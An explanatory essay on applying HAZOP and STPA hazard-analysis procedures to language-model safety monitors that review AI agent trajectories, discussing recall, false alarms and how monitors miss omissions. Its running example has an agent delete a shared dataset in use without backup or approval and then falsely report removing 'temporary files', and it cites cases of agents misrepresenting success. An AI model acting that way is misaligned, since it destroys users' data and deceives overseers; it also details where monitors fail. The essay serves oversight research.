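# Structured hazard analysis for language model safety monitors: does it make them more complete?

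## What a safety monitor does and what it means for one to be complete

A safety monitor is a language model that reads the record of what an AI agent did, or is about to do, and flags danger. AI companies use monitors on coding assistants and internal research agents because people cannot read everything those agents do. A monitor can fail by overlooking a whole kind of danger. Safety engineers have long faced the same problem with chemical plants and aircraft, and they use set procedures to address it. In HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, they apply a fixed list of guidewords such as NO, MORE and REVERSE to each step of a process. In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they ask four fixed questions about every command that one part of a system gives another. It is an open question whether a monitor that follows such a procedure misses less than one that reasons in no set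 order, and the answer depends a good deal on what "misses less" means.

### Agents, trajectories and monitors

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that it works in a loop, making one decision after another and working out for itself how to do the task. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the instructions, any visible reasoning by the agent, the tool calls, their results and the final report.

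Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a staging server, a machine for trying out software before release. The company's rules require a backup before deletion and the owner's approval for shared folders. The agent's trajectory has six steps:

1. It measures disk use.
2. It lists the largest folders.
3. It opens a shared folder and finds a dataset that someone read yesterday.
4. It deletes the dataset.
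5. It measures disk use again.
6. It reports that it "removed temporary files".

The agent deleted the wrong target. It omitted the backup and it omitted the approval. Its report is false.

The case is invented, but similar ones occur in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only local copies. Agents also make false reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

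Monitors differ a lot in what they receive. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gets the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the proposed tool call with its complete arguments, a description of the tool and notes on its effects, but none of the agent's reasoning. Auto mode, the permission system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives its monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent's justifications cannot sway the verdict, and removes tool results because hostile instructions usually enter there. When its engineers put both back, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

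That choice can deprive the monitor of facts it needs. In the disk-space case, the date someone last read the dataset appears only in a tool result. A monitor with auto mode's original inputs would receive the deletion command but no evidence that the data was in use, and no list of questions could supply that evidence. Anthropic has since filled some gaps of this sort. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor now receives the repository's current status before any command that could discard uncommitted work.

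When a monitor runs matters as much as what it reads. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes checks before execution, which decide whether a proposed tool call should go ahead, from checks afterwards, which inspect the record for audit and repair. Only a monitor that runs before step 4 can save the dataset. The false report does not exist yet at that point, so catching it requires a monitor that reads the finished trajectory. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both run after-the-fact monitors on their internal agents, backed by human reviewers.

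A monitor can also read the trajectory as it grows and pause the session if needed, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The company built this monitor after finding that steps which look acceptable one at a time can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. Reading that much takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. A procedure that adds questions increases that overhead.

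A safety monitor outputs either a yes/no flag or a score. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* returns Allow or Block, and the system treats an invalid answer or a timeout as Block. Severity scores suit finished trajectories better because a reviewer can start with the worst. Anthropic re-graded past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. One drawback of scores is that models use the same scale differently. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding trajectories from 1 to 10, with undesirable deletions among the five types of failure, and found that some models judge systematically more harshly than others.

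A monitor turns a score into a flag by comparing it with a chosen threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines this rule for a monitor that follows a model's output as it appears. At each step *t*, the monitor has a safety score *s<sub>t</sub>*, where low means dangerous, and it raises an alarm the first time *s<sub>t</sub>* falls below a threshold λ. A higher λ makes an alarm more likely.

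### Two things called chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Both the agent and the monitor can write one, so the phrase refers to two practices.

In the usual sense, a safety monitor reads the agent's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses the term the same way. Reading the chain of thought is useful because an agent may write down an intention that its actions alone would not reveal.

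In the other sense, the monitor writes its own chain of thought before giving a verdict, whatever material it is reading. Dubois and colleagues recommend a similar practice, asking a monitor for its explanation before its grade.

In auto mode, the monitor reasons about the agent's actions without seeing the agent's own reasoning. Its first stage answers only yes or no to whether an action should be blocked, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, a second stage reasons in its own words about the same input. Anthropic found that the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of 52 real examples. Because the second stage runs only on actions the first stage has flagged, it can remove flags but not add them, so this increase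 doesn't show that reasoning itself makes monitors miss things.

In a monitor, HAZOP and STPA are ways of organising the monitor's own chain of thought. They can work whether or not the monitor has access to the agent's chain of thought.

### Two senses of "complete"

A hazard is a state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss someone wants to avoid. Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of hazard that a procedure makes the monitor consider. Recall is the share of real problems in a set of trajectories that the monitor flags.

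A monitor can miss a problem because its instructions don't cover it, or because it misjudges something they do cover. A monitor told to look for leaked passwords may pass the disk-space trajectory without considering deletion, which is a failure of coverage. A monitor told to check whether the owner approved the deletion has coverage on that point, but it still misses the problem if it accepts the request to free disk space as approval.

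Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode look like the mistaken approval. The monitor correctly identified the dangerous act, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic's prompt already takes the monitor through rules for blocking, then exceptions, then the user's intent, before it decides, so adding questions would probably not have prevented these errors. Anthropic reports that it also tried rewording the prompt and found no fix that did more good than harm.

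Neither quantity is easy to measure. Measuring coverage requires a complete list of the relevant hazards, which nobody has. OpenAI, for example, found its long-running model doing unwanted things that none of its existing pre-deployment evaluations had captured. In practice, researchers measure coverage against a partial list, such as one drawn up by an expert or taken from past incidents.

Measuring recall requires knowing which problems the monitor missed, and nobody has flagged those. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to sample and read unflagged trajectories. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a monitor for cheating against examples its staff had found by hand, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Companies often build artificial attacks and count how many the monitor flags. GovAI points out that a later filter may discard a flagged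 transcript before any person reads it, so the monitor's recall can be higher than that of the whole system. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, since employees may catch only the obvious cases.

Completeness can also be measured by trajectory or by fault. The disk-space trajectory contains four faults, so a monitor that flags it only for the missing backup scores one out of one by trajectory and one out of four by fault. That flag is enough to stop the agent, but the count by fault is more informative when judging whether a procedure makes a monitor more thorough.

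### Why recall needs a second number

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless trajectories or actions that a monitor flags. Take 1,000 trajectories, of which 20 contain a real problem and 980 are harmless, and count by trajectory:

| Monitor | Problem trajectories flagged | Harmless trajectories flagged | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 80% | 5% |
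| Flags at random, half the time | 10 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 50% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 100% | 100% |

The monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because the reviewer still has to check all 1,000 trajectories. The monitor that judges trajectories leaves the reviewer 65 flags to check, and only 16 of them, about one in four, are real problems. Because problems are rare, false alarms on even a small percentage of harmless trajectories can outnumber them.

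For the same reason, a rise in recall alone proves little. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a model as judge on 72 agent trajectories, 38 with violations and 34 safe. Judging each step without context, the model caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe trajectories. With the three previous steps as context, it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%. That is two more violations caught and three more false alarms, too few cases to settle anything about context. But the results illustrate how recall can rise because a judge flags more trajectories overall, without getting better at telling safe from unsafe.

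A better monitor catches more errors at the same false alarm rate. In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to mathematics problems with two different scores. One came from a separate model trained to check reasoning steps, and the other from the solver's own word-by-word probabilities. At a false alarm rate near 30%, the separate checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's probabilities caught around half. Because the false alarm rate was the same, a general tendency to flag more solutions cannot explain the gap. A fair test of a structured monitor, which must go through prescribed steps or questions before giving its verdict, would also hold the false alarm rate constant.

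### What has to hold for a procedure to help

A hazard-analysis procedure improves a monitor only if it makes the monitor generate more questions than it would unprompted. Those questions have to cover relevant hazards that the monitor would otherwise have left out, and examining those hazards has to reveal real problems it would have missed. The false alarm rate also has to stay tolerable.

The chain can break at any point, and evidence that one link holds doesn't show that the next one does. Twenty extra questions about how the agent measured disk use would not help the monitor detect the missing backup. A study that counts the hazards on an analyst's list measures coverage but doesn't test recall. Each added question also creates another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks a harmless trajectory against 20 questions, each with a 1% chance of a mistaken flag, and any flag raises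 an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. This assumes the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, so the true figure would likely be lower, but it would still tend to rise with the number of questions.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what a flag sets off. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the agent can easily try again. Auto mode works roughly like that. A mistaken block usually leads to one retry, and it takes three blocks in a row or 20 in a session to bring in a person or trigger a shutdown. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule the alert out within 30 minutes. An 18% false alarm rate might be a nuisance in auto mode but would be unworkable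 if each alarm paged three teams.

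## How guidewords generate questions about an agent's steps

HAZOP began in the early 1960s, when a team of three at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) spent four months, at three days a week, reviewing the plans for a phenol plant (SCI, *Safety first*, 2016). The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz* credits the idea to Ken Gee, a production manager. Gee took critical examination, a technique ICI used to review management decisions, and applied it to the plant's design. ICI refined the method and extended it to all its processes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers first offered a course to outsiders in 1974, soon after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical plant in England, and it filled up. Rausand (2005) dates the first published guide to 1977.

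### The procedure and the guidewords

A HAZOP team usually has three to eight members, according to Primatech, a process-safety firm. Working from drawings, they divide the system into nodes, which in a chemical plant are mostly pipe sections and vessels. For each node, the team does the following:

1. They state the design intent, meaning what the designers want the node to do.
2. They pick out the properties that matter to that intent, such as flow, temperature or pressure.
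3. They pair each property with each guideword. A pair that makes sense gives a deviation, so NO and flow give "no flow".
4. They work out what could cause the deviation, what its consequences would be and which safeguards already exist.
5. They record all this on a worksheet, with any change they recommend.

Discussing one pair can take a long time. In an example record from Turner (2018), *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, "no flow" at one node leads to six separate entries and about 52 minutes of discussion. Turner also describes an eight-day study that covered 24 nodes at an average of 2 hours 25 minutes each.

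HAZOP has seven basic guidewords. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has a separate table of guidewords for clock time and for order or sequence. Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* lists four of these, for a total of eleven. The examples here come from the disk-space task.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intent happens | The agent makes no backup |
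| MORE | Too much, in quantity | It deletes ten folders when one would do |
| LESS | Too little, in quantity | It frees too little space |
| AS WELL AS | The intent happens, and something else too | It deletes the old files and a colleague's settings |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | It backs up the data but not the index needed to read it |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | It restores old files and fills the disk |
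| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | It deletes a dataset in use, not disused files |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | It deletes at noon instead of overnight |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | It deletes after the disk has filled up |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | It deletes before making the backup |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | It asks for approval once the data is gone |

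### Treating a trajectory as a process

HAZOP can be applied to an agent's work with little change. The IEC standard allows a node to be a step in a sequence of operations, and its broad definition of "material" includes data and software. Each step in an agent's trajectory can therefore be a node. The design intent comes from the user's request and the rules the agent works under. The monitor prompt in *HINTBench* (2026) similarly treats the system message as defining what the agent can do and the user's message as defining what it should do. *POIROT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in groups of agents, also begins by listing each place where an error could arise and the normal behaviour there.

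Six properties cover most of what matters about a step:

- target: what the agent acts on
- scope: how much of it the agent affects
- authority: whose permission the agent has
- timing: when the agent acts, and in what order
- information used: what the agent relies on
- report: what the agent tells people about its work

Other choices of properties would be defensible, and IEC concedes that the selection is partly subjective. At least two of the six properties have counterparts in existing monitors. The *StepGuard* (2026) prompt for judging single steps defines an action as unsafe if it exceeds the authorised scope or relies on untrusted information.

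Applying guidewords to an agent's steps changes the kind of question they generate. A HAZOP team examines a design and asks how flow could stop, whereas a monitor reviewing a finished trajectory checks whether the agent skipped the backup. The columns for causes, consequences and safeguards then help it judge how serious the fault is. Checking an action before the agent carries it out is closer to the original method, because the harm is still hypothetical.

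### The deletion and the final report

Step 4 of the disk-space trajectory is the deletion. Its design intent might read: "Delete data that nobody needs, to free space on the staging server, after backing it up and, in a shared folder, with the owner's approval." The guidewords then yield questions such as these:

| Pair | Question for the monitor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target, OTHER THAN | Did the agent delete something other than data nobody needs? | Yes. Someone read the dataset yesterday. |
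| Target, AS WELL AS | Did the deletion damage anything besides the dataset? | Unknown. The agent never checked what depended on it. |
| Scope, MORE | Did the agent delete more than the task required? | Unknown. The user named no amount. |
| Authority, NO | Did the agent act without the folder owner's approval? | Yes. The trajectory contains no approval. |
| Timing, BEFORE | Did the agent delete the data before doing something that should have come first? | Yes. It had made no backup. |
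| Information used, PART OF | Did the agent disregard some of what it had learned? | Yes. It had the date of the last reading from step 3. |

Step 6 is the final report. The intent is to tell the user accurately what the agent deleted and whether it followed the rules.

| Pair | Question for the monitor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report, NO | Did the agent finish without reporting? | No. |
| Report, PART OF | Did the agent leave out something the user needs to know? | Yes. It mentioned neither the shared folder nor the missing backup and approval. |
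| Report, AS WELL AS | Did the agent add a claim to extra work, such as a backup it never made? | No. |
| Report, OTHER THAN | Did the agent describe something other than what it did? | Yes. It called a dataset in use "temporary files". |
| Information used, NO | Did the agent report without checking the result? | No. It measured disk use in step 5. |

These questions find all four faults, but that proves little, since anyone who knows the faults can choose pairs that find them. Some faults come up twice. The missing backup, for example, is a timing deviation at step 4 and an omission from the report at step 6. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operating companies, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues describe this redundancy as a strength because it gives the team a second chance. They add that it can make the work tedious and make people less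 interested in proposing causes and consequences.

A complete worksheet entry for the missing backup would contain more than a yes. The deviation is "deletion before backup". A possible cause is that the agent mistook the dataset for scratch data. The consequence is permanent loss unless another copy exists, and the only safeguard in the trajectory is the rule that the agent broke. Primatech warns that novices confuse these categories. When asked how REVERSE applies to replacing a check valve, they may answer "improper maintenance", which is a cause. The deviation is a valve installed backwards. A monitor that similarly looks for consequences instead of deviations may pass the deletion because nobody has complained about lost data yet.

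The missing backup also shows a weakness in using steps as nodes. The agent never made one, so the trajectory has no backup step to examine. The monitor finds the fault only because the intent for the deletion mentions a backup. HAZOP has the same limit in industry. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) quotes the standard's warning that a study can consider only the parts that appear on the design representation. One remedy is what Primatech calls a global node, which represents the whole process. For an agent, the global node would be the entire task, and the monitor could use it to check for missing steps and for harm that builds up over several steps.

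### Cutting down 396 pairs

Applying the method in full produces far more than those 11 questions. Six steps, six properties and eleven guidewords give 6 × 6 × 11 = 396 questions, and a global node would add another 66. A trajectory of 200 steps would give 13,200. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this growth as a combinatorial explosion. If each question has the 1% chance of a mistaken flag assumed earlier, a monitor that used all 396 would raise a false alarm on about 98% of harmless trajectories.

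Most of the pairs are meaningless. "No temperature" is Primatech's example from a chemical plant, and LATE paired with scope makes no more sense for a deletion. Study leaders therefore usually choose the applicable pairs in advance, a practice that the standard has endorsed since 2016. For the disk-space task, a leader might keep these:

| Property | Guidewords kept |
|---|---|
| Target | AS WELL AS, OTHER THAN |
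| Scope | MORE, LESS |
| Authority | NO, PART OF, OTHER THAN |
| Timing | EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER |
| Information used | NO, PART OF, OTHER THAN |
| Report | NO, AS WELL AS, PART OF, OTHER THAN |

That leaves 18 pairs for each step, or 108 in all. The leader could also skip the four steps that only read or measure, drop the report pairs from the deletion step, and ask only about information and reporting at the final step. The monitor would then have 21 questions, 14 for the deletion and 7 for the report. On the same 1% assumption, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 19%.

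Each cut can remove a question about a real hazard. Step 3 only reads, but it opens a shared folder. If the folder held salary records, opening it could be the most serious fault in the trajectory, and none of the monitor's questions would cover it.

A pair can also look meaningless until someone finds the right reading. EARLY paired with information used seems odd, and the shortened list omits it, but it could mean relying on information that the agent gathered too early. If a colleague saved new work to the folder between steps 3 and 4, the agent would delete a file it had never seen. In Primatech's chemical example, "as well as flow" means nothing as it stands, but an analyst who asks what else could happen during flow may think of a reaction that blocks the pipe. Primatech therefore advises leaders who choose pairs in advance to let the team suggest further interpretations.

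Analysts can also reduce the count by merging nodes. A monitor could treat steps 1 to 3 as a single node for surveying the disk. Primatech says the equivalent in chemical plants, the "super node", speeds up a study but complicates the analysis and may cause the team to miss scenarios.

### Why omissions need a written intent

NO and PART OF are probably the most useful guidewords for a language model because they cover steps that are missing or incomplete. An agent that deletes the wrong folder leaves a command in the trajectory that a monitor can examine, but an agent that fails to make a backup leaves no such command.

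Language models have a documented weakness in noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original text and a copy with pieces removed, then asking which pieces were missing. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2%, which combines how many of the missing pieces a model finds with how many of its answers are right. No model scored above 40% on code changes. When the researchers instead inserted lines for the models to find, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2% on code changes and nearly 99.5% on poems. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is absent.

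Those models are old, but a similar gap appears in newer work on medical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that reads a consultation transcript can find errors in the resulting clinical note. The main measure was how often the judge scored a flawed note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Telling the judge to also check completeness raised both detection and false alarms.

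The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. On a held-out set of omissions, this approach scored 0.786, compared with 0.531 to 0.649 across three runs of the best judge that gave one overall score. Giving a judge a fact list but still asking for one overall score accounted for about a third of the gain, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. When the judgement was instead split into general criteria, each with its own open question, the judge scored 0.568.

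That last result matters for HAZOP because a bare guideword is also a general criterion. "Did the agent leave anything out?" is close to the question on which the judges did badly, while the kind that worked is closer to "Did the agent back up the dataset before deleting it?" The guideword NO produces that more specific question only if somebody has already written down that the agent should make a backup.

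The evidence comes from clinical notes, and the improvement still leaves most omissions undetected. When the judge saw a note without its correct version, the method that detected the most omissions caught 36.9% of the notes that had one, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Omissions may well be harder to detect in agent trajectories, because there may be no written record of everything the agent should do. For the clinical notes, a transcript contained every fact that the researchers expected in the note.

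The disk-space task has such a gap. The rules mention backup and approval, but neither the rules nor the request forbids deleting data that someone still uses. The monitor has to infer that the agent should delete only data that nobody needs. If it doesn't, the guidewords won't generate the question about the wrong target. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. Anything absent from the intent is therefore outside the analysis. Primatech makes the same point about chemical plants and complains that teams often pick properties from a checklist instead of working out the intent.

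An intent can also be wrong. If a user asks an agent to steal passwords and the agent complies, it has not deviated from the request, so the intent has to include rules that override the user. *StepGuard* similarly treats following a harmful intent as unsafe in itself. The guidewords also can't resolve ambiguity in the intent, such as whether "clean up old branches" includes the remote ones.

Defining the intent too strictly produces false alarms. In one version of the fact-checking method, Fox and colleagues extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them. This version flagged 98.7% of the correct notes, because no real note contains everything said in a consultation. A monitor that treated every sensible precaution as part of the intent would probably have the same problem.

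Fox and colleagues' better method extracts the facts before the judge sees the note, so the note cannot influence which facts are listed. Similarly, an agent's monitor would write the intent from the request and the rules before reading what the agent did. Otherwise, a monitor that has just read a deletion command might describe the intent as "delete the largest folder" and find no deviation.

### Complete in form

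Primatech claims that a standard guideword applied to a property can generate any conceivable deviation from the design intent. A good argument for this is that, in any deviation, either none of what was intended happened, only some of it did, all of it did with something extra, or something else happened instead. MORE and LESS cover errors of quantity, and the timing guidewords cover errors of order and clock time. OTHER THAN covers any deviation that fits nowhere else.

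The last category, "something other than the intent happened", makes the list exhaustive because it covers every possible substitution. But it doesn't name any of them, so an exhaustive list guarantees less than it seems to. Rushton and colleagues say that HAZOP considers a highly complete set of deviations, but they note that some guidewords are so broad that they are hard to cover fully. Even when a team considers the right deviation, it may fail to recognise a cause or consequence.

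Suppose that a program on another server reads the deleted dataset every night to prepare invoices. Pairing the target with AS WELL AS prompts the monitor to ask what else the deletion damaged, but the monitor still has to think of scheduled programs on other machines. If it considers only neighbouring files, it will answer that nothing else was damaged, and the worksheet will still show that it considered the pair. The guideword list therefore guarantees coverage only of abstract pairs. Recall, meaning how many of the concrete hazards human teams or language models find, has to be measured.

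The HAZOP literature treats guidewords as prompts for thought. IEC calls deviations "triggering devices" that should stimulate the team to imagine how something might go wrong and what might follow, and it does not count "checklist HAZOP" as HAZOP. SCI says the technique requires intuition and good judgement, and Primatech warns that teams who select deviations by rote will probably miss important ones. On this view, a monitor that answers 21 fixed yes-or-no questions follows the format of a HAZOP but omits the imaginative work that finds unfamiliar hazards. This problem is separate from any fatigue that a long list may cause.

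In the clinical results, by contrast, fixed questions with separate verdicts did better than open ones. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two approaches suit different guidewords. For NO and PART OF, a monitor can compare the trajectory with a written list, item by item. AS WELL AS and OTHER THAN concern things that nobody listed, so the monitor has to propose concrete cases, such as the nightly invoice program, before it can check anything.

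## How control-action analysis finds missing and mistimed actions

In a HAZOP of the disk-space task, the monitor finds the missing backup only if someone has already included a backup in the intent of the deletion. STPA finds the same fault by starting from the losses the analysts want to avoid and working out which commands should pass between the parts of the system. The analysts then consider how each command could go wrong, including the case where nobody gives it.

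The method is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches STPA, give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors in the legs also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements didn't cover it, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running until there was an active landing signal. The safety assessors overlooked the gap because they relied on methods that look for failures.

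An agent's work can go wrong in the same way, even when every part follows its rules. Suppose the agent backs up the dataset and asks the folder's owner for approval to delete it, but the request form shows only the folder's name. The owner remembers the folder as holding old test files and approves. The agent deletes the dataset, and that night the program that prepares invoices has no data to read, so the invoices don't go out.

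### The four stages

Leveson and Thomas divide an analysis into four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back.
3. They examine each control action for ways it could lead to a hazard.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

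A loss can involve anything the stakeholders value, such as lives, data or a reputation. Something counts as a hazard even if it would lead to a loss only under the worst conditions outside the system. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual parts of the system in them, because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint. For example, the hazard "needed data has no recoverable copy" becomes the constraint "needed data must always have a recoverable copy."

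A control structure consists of loops in which a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions partly based on its process model, which is its beliefs about what it controls. An agent can be both a controller and a controlled process, since it takes commands from a user and gives commands to a file system. A command drawn in the structure shows only that a channel for it exists. The controller may never send the command, and the controlled process may not carry it out.

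At the third stage, the analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

1. **Not providing:** the controller does not provide the action, and its absence leads to a hazard.
2. **Providing:** the controller provides the action, and this leads to a hazard.
3. **Wrong timing or order:** the controller provides an action that could have been safe, but does so too early, too late or out of order.
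4. **Wrong duration:** the controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long. This type applies only to actions that last for some time.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete" because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives may be wrong for the situation, start at the wrong moment or last the wrong length of time. But the "providing" category is as broad as HAZOP's OTHER THAN. For example, it includes every deletion of a wrong file but doesn't specify which files are wrong to delete. The handbook therefore adds subcategories for commands that are excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction.

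For the fourth stage, Thomas has since proposed a stricter procedure that sorts loss scenarios by where in the loop the trouble arises. Applied to the deletion of a dataset in use, it gives four kinds of explanation:

| Where the trouble arises | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The agent had the date of the last reading and deleted the dataset anyway |
| Feedback | The folder listing gave the agent an outdated date |
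| Control path | The agent cancelled the deletion, but an earlier copy of the command was still in a queue and ran |
| Controlled process | The file system removed the dataset under an automatic expiry rule, without any command |

In the disk-space trajectory, the fault is in the controller, because step 3 gave the agent the date. A monitor can flag the deletion without locating the fault, but whoever repairs the system needs to know where it is, because a more accurate folder listing wouldn't help an agent that disregards it. Thomas, who developed the procedure, reports that analysts found previously overlooked scenarios in every real project that tried it, and that it takes longer to teach. He gives no counts of what analysts found with and without it.

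### The disk-space task as a control structure

Suppose the company wants to avoid losing data, interrupting people's work and making decisions on false information. Four hazards follow:

- People cannot reach data they need.
- Data that somebody needs has no recoverable copy.
- The user has a false picture of what the server holds.
- The server has too little free space.

The control structure has four parts: the user, the agent, the approval gate and the file system. The user, at the top, gives the agent its task. The approval gate is a program that passes the agent's requests to the owner of a shared folder and returns the owner's answer. It doesn't lock the folder, so the agent can delete files without asking. The file system, at the bottom, carries out the agent's commands.

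| From | To | What it sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | The task and the company's rules | The final report |
| Agent | Approval gate | A request to delete from a shared folder | The owner's answer |
| Agent | File system | Commands to back up and delete | Folder sizes, dates of last reading, results of commands |

The agent therefore has four actions to analyse: back up, request approval, delete and report. Strictly speaking, a report to the user is feedback, and so is a request to someone with the authority to refuse. Treating them as control actions is convenient here because the agent can omit or mistime them like any other action. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control actions with feedback rarely changes the results much, since analysts examine missing and delayed feedback at the fourth stage anyway.

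Four actions and four types give 16 slots:

| Action | Not providing | Providing | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | The agent deletes needed data without making a backup | It writes the backup over the only good older copy | It starts the backup after the deletion | It stops the backup before copying everything |
| Request approval | It deletes from a shared folder without asking | It asks with a misleading description of the data | It asks after the deletion | Not applicable: a request is a single message |
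| Delete | It leaves disused files in place while the disk fills up | It deletes data that somebody is using | It deletes before the owner has answered | It goes on deleting after it has freed enough space |
| Report | It finishes without mentioning the deletion | It gives a false description of what it deleted | It reports the deletion too late for anyone to restore the data | Not applicable: a report is a single message |

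Fourteen slots in the table have an entry and two are "not applicable". Leveson and Thomas recommend checking every "not applicable", because an analyst can use it to skip a hard case. For instance, an agent might wait only a minute for the owner's answer. The table already covers this as a deletion before the owner has answered, though it may look like a problem with the duration of the request.

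All four faults in the trajectory fit the analysis's categories, though this is a weak test, as it was with the HAZOP questions. The missing backup and the missing approval are actions not provided, and the wrong deletion and the false report are actions provided when they shouldn't have been.

### From slots to questions

A slot needs more detail before it becomes a question that a monitor can answer. In the handbook, an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. The context matters most for a monitor. A monitor given only the question "Did the agent delete anything?" would flag every clean-up job, even though deletion is unsafe only in some circumstances.

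Three of the slots become these questions:

| Unsafe control action, with its context | Hazard | Question for the monitor | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not back up data when it is about to delete the only copy | No recoverable copy | Before each deletion, had the agent finished a backup of that data, or did the trajectory show another copy? | No. The trajectory shows neither. |
| The agent deletes from a shared folder before the owner has answered | People cannot reach data they need | When the agent gave the command, had the owner already approved the deletion of this data? | No. The agent never asked. |
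| The agent reports the deletion when its description doesn't match the data | The user has a false picture | Does the report's description fit the location and last use of what the agent deleted? | No. Someone had read the "temporary files" the day before. |

A timing problem can overlap with an omission. The answer to the second question is the same for an agent that asks and then deletes without waiting for a reply as for one that never asks. A monitor that only searched the trajectory for a request would pass the agent that didn't wait.

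Leveson and Thomas say the context must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. An analyst following this rule would write "The agent deletes the dataset when somebody is using it" and put "The agent deletes the dataset when it wrongly thinks nobody is using it" with the loss scenarios. The rule is useful for monitors that don't receive the agent's reasoning, such as the one in auto mode, because they have no direct evidence of what the agent believed.

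The handbook also requires analysts to list an unsafe control action even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. This rule makes sense for designing a system but suits monitors less well. A monitor that followed it would flag a missing backup on a server that saves a full copy of its disk every hour, and the reviewer would probably count this as a false alarm. The question about backups avoids this problem by accepting evidence of another copy.

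### Where the question about the backup comes from

The table has a row for backing up because the analysts drew the control structure before the run, using the actions the agent was supposed to have available. A list compiled from the trajectory alone would contain only measuring, listing, opening, deleting and reporting, so a monitor using it would have nowhere to record that the agent never made a backup.

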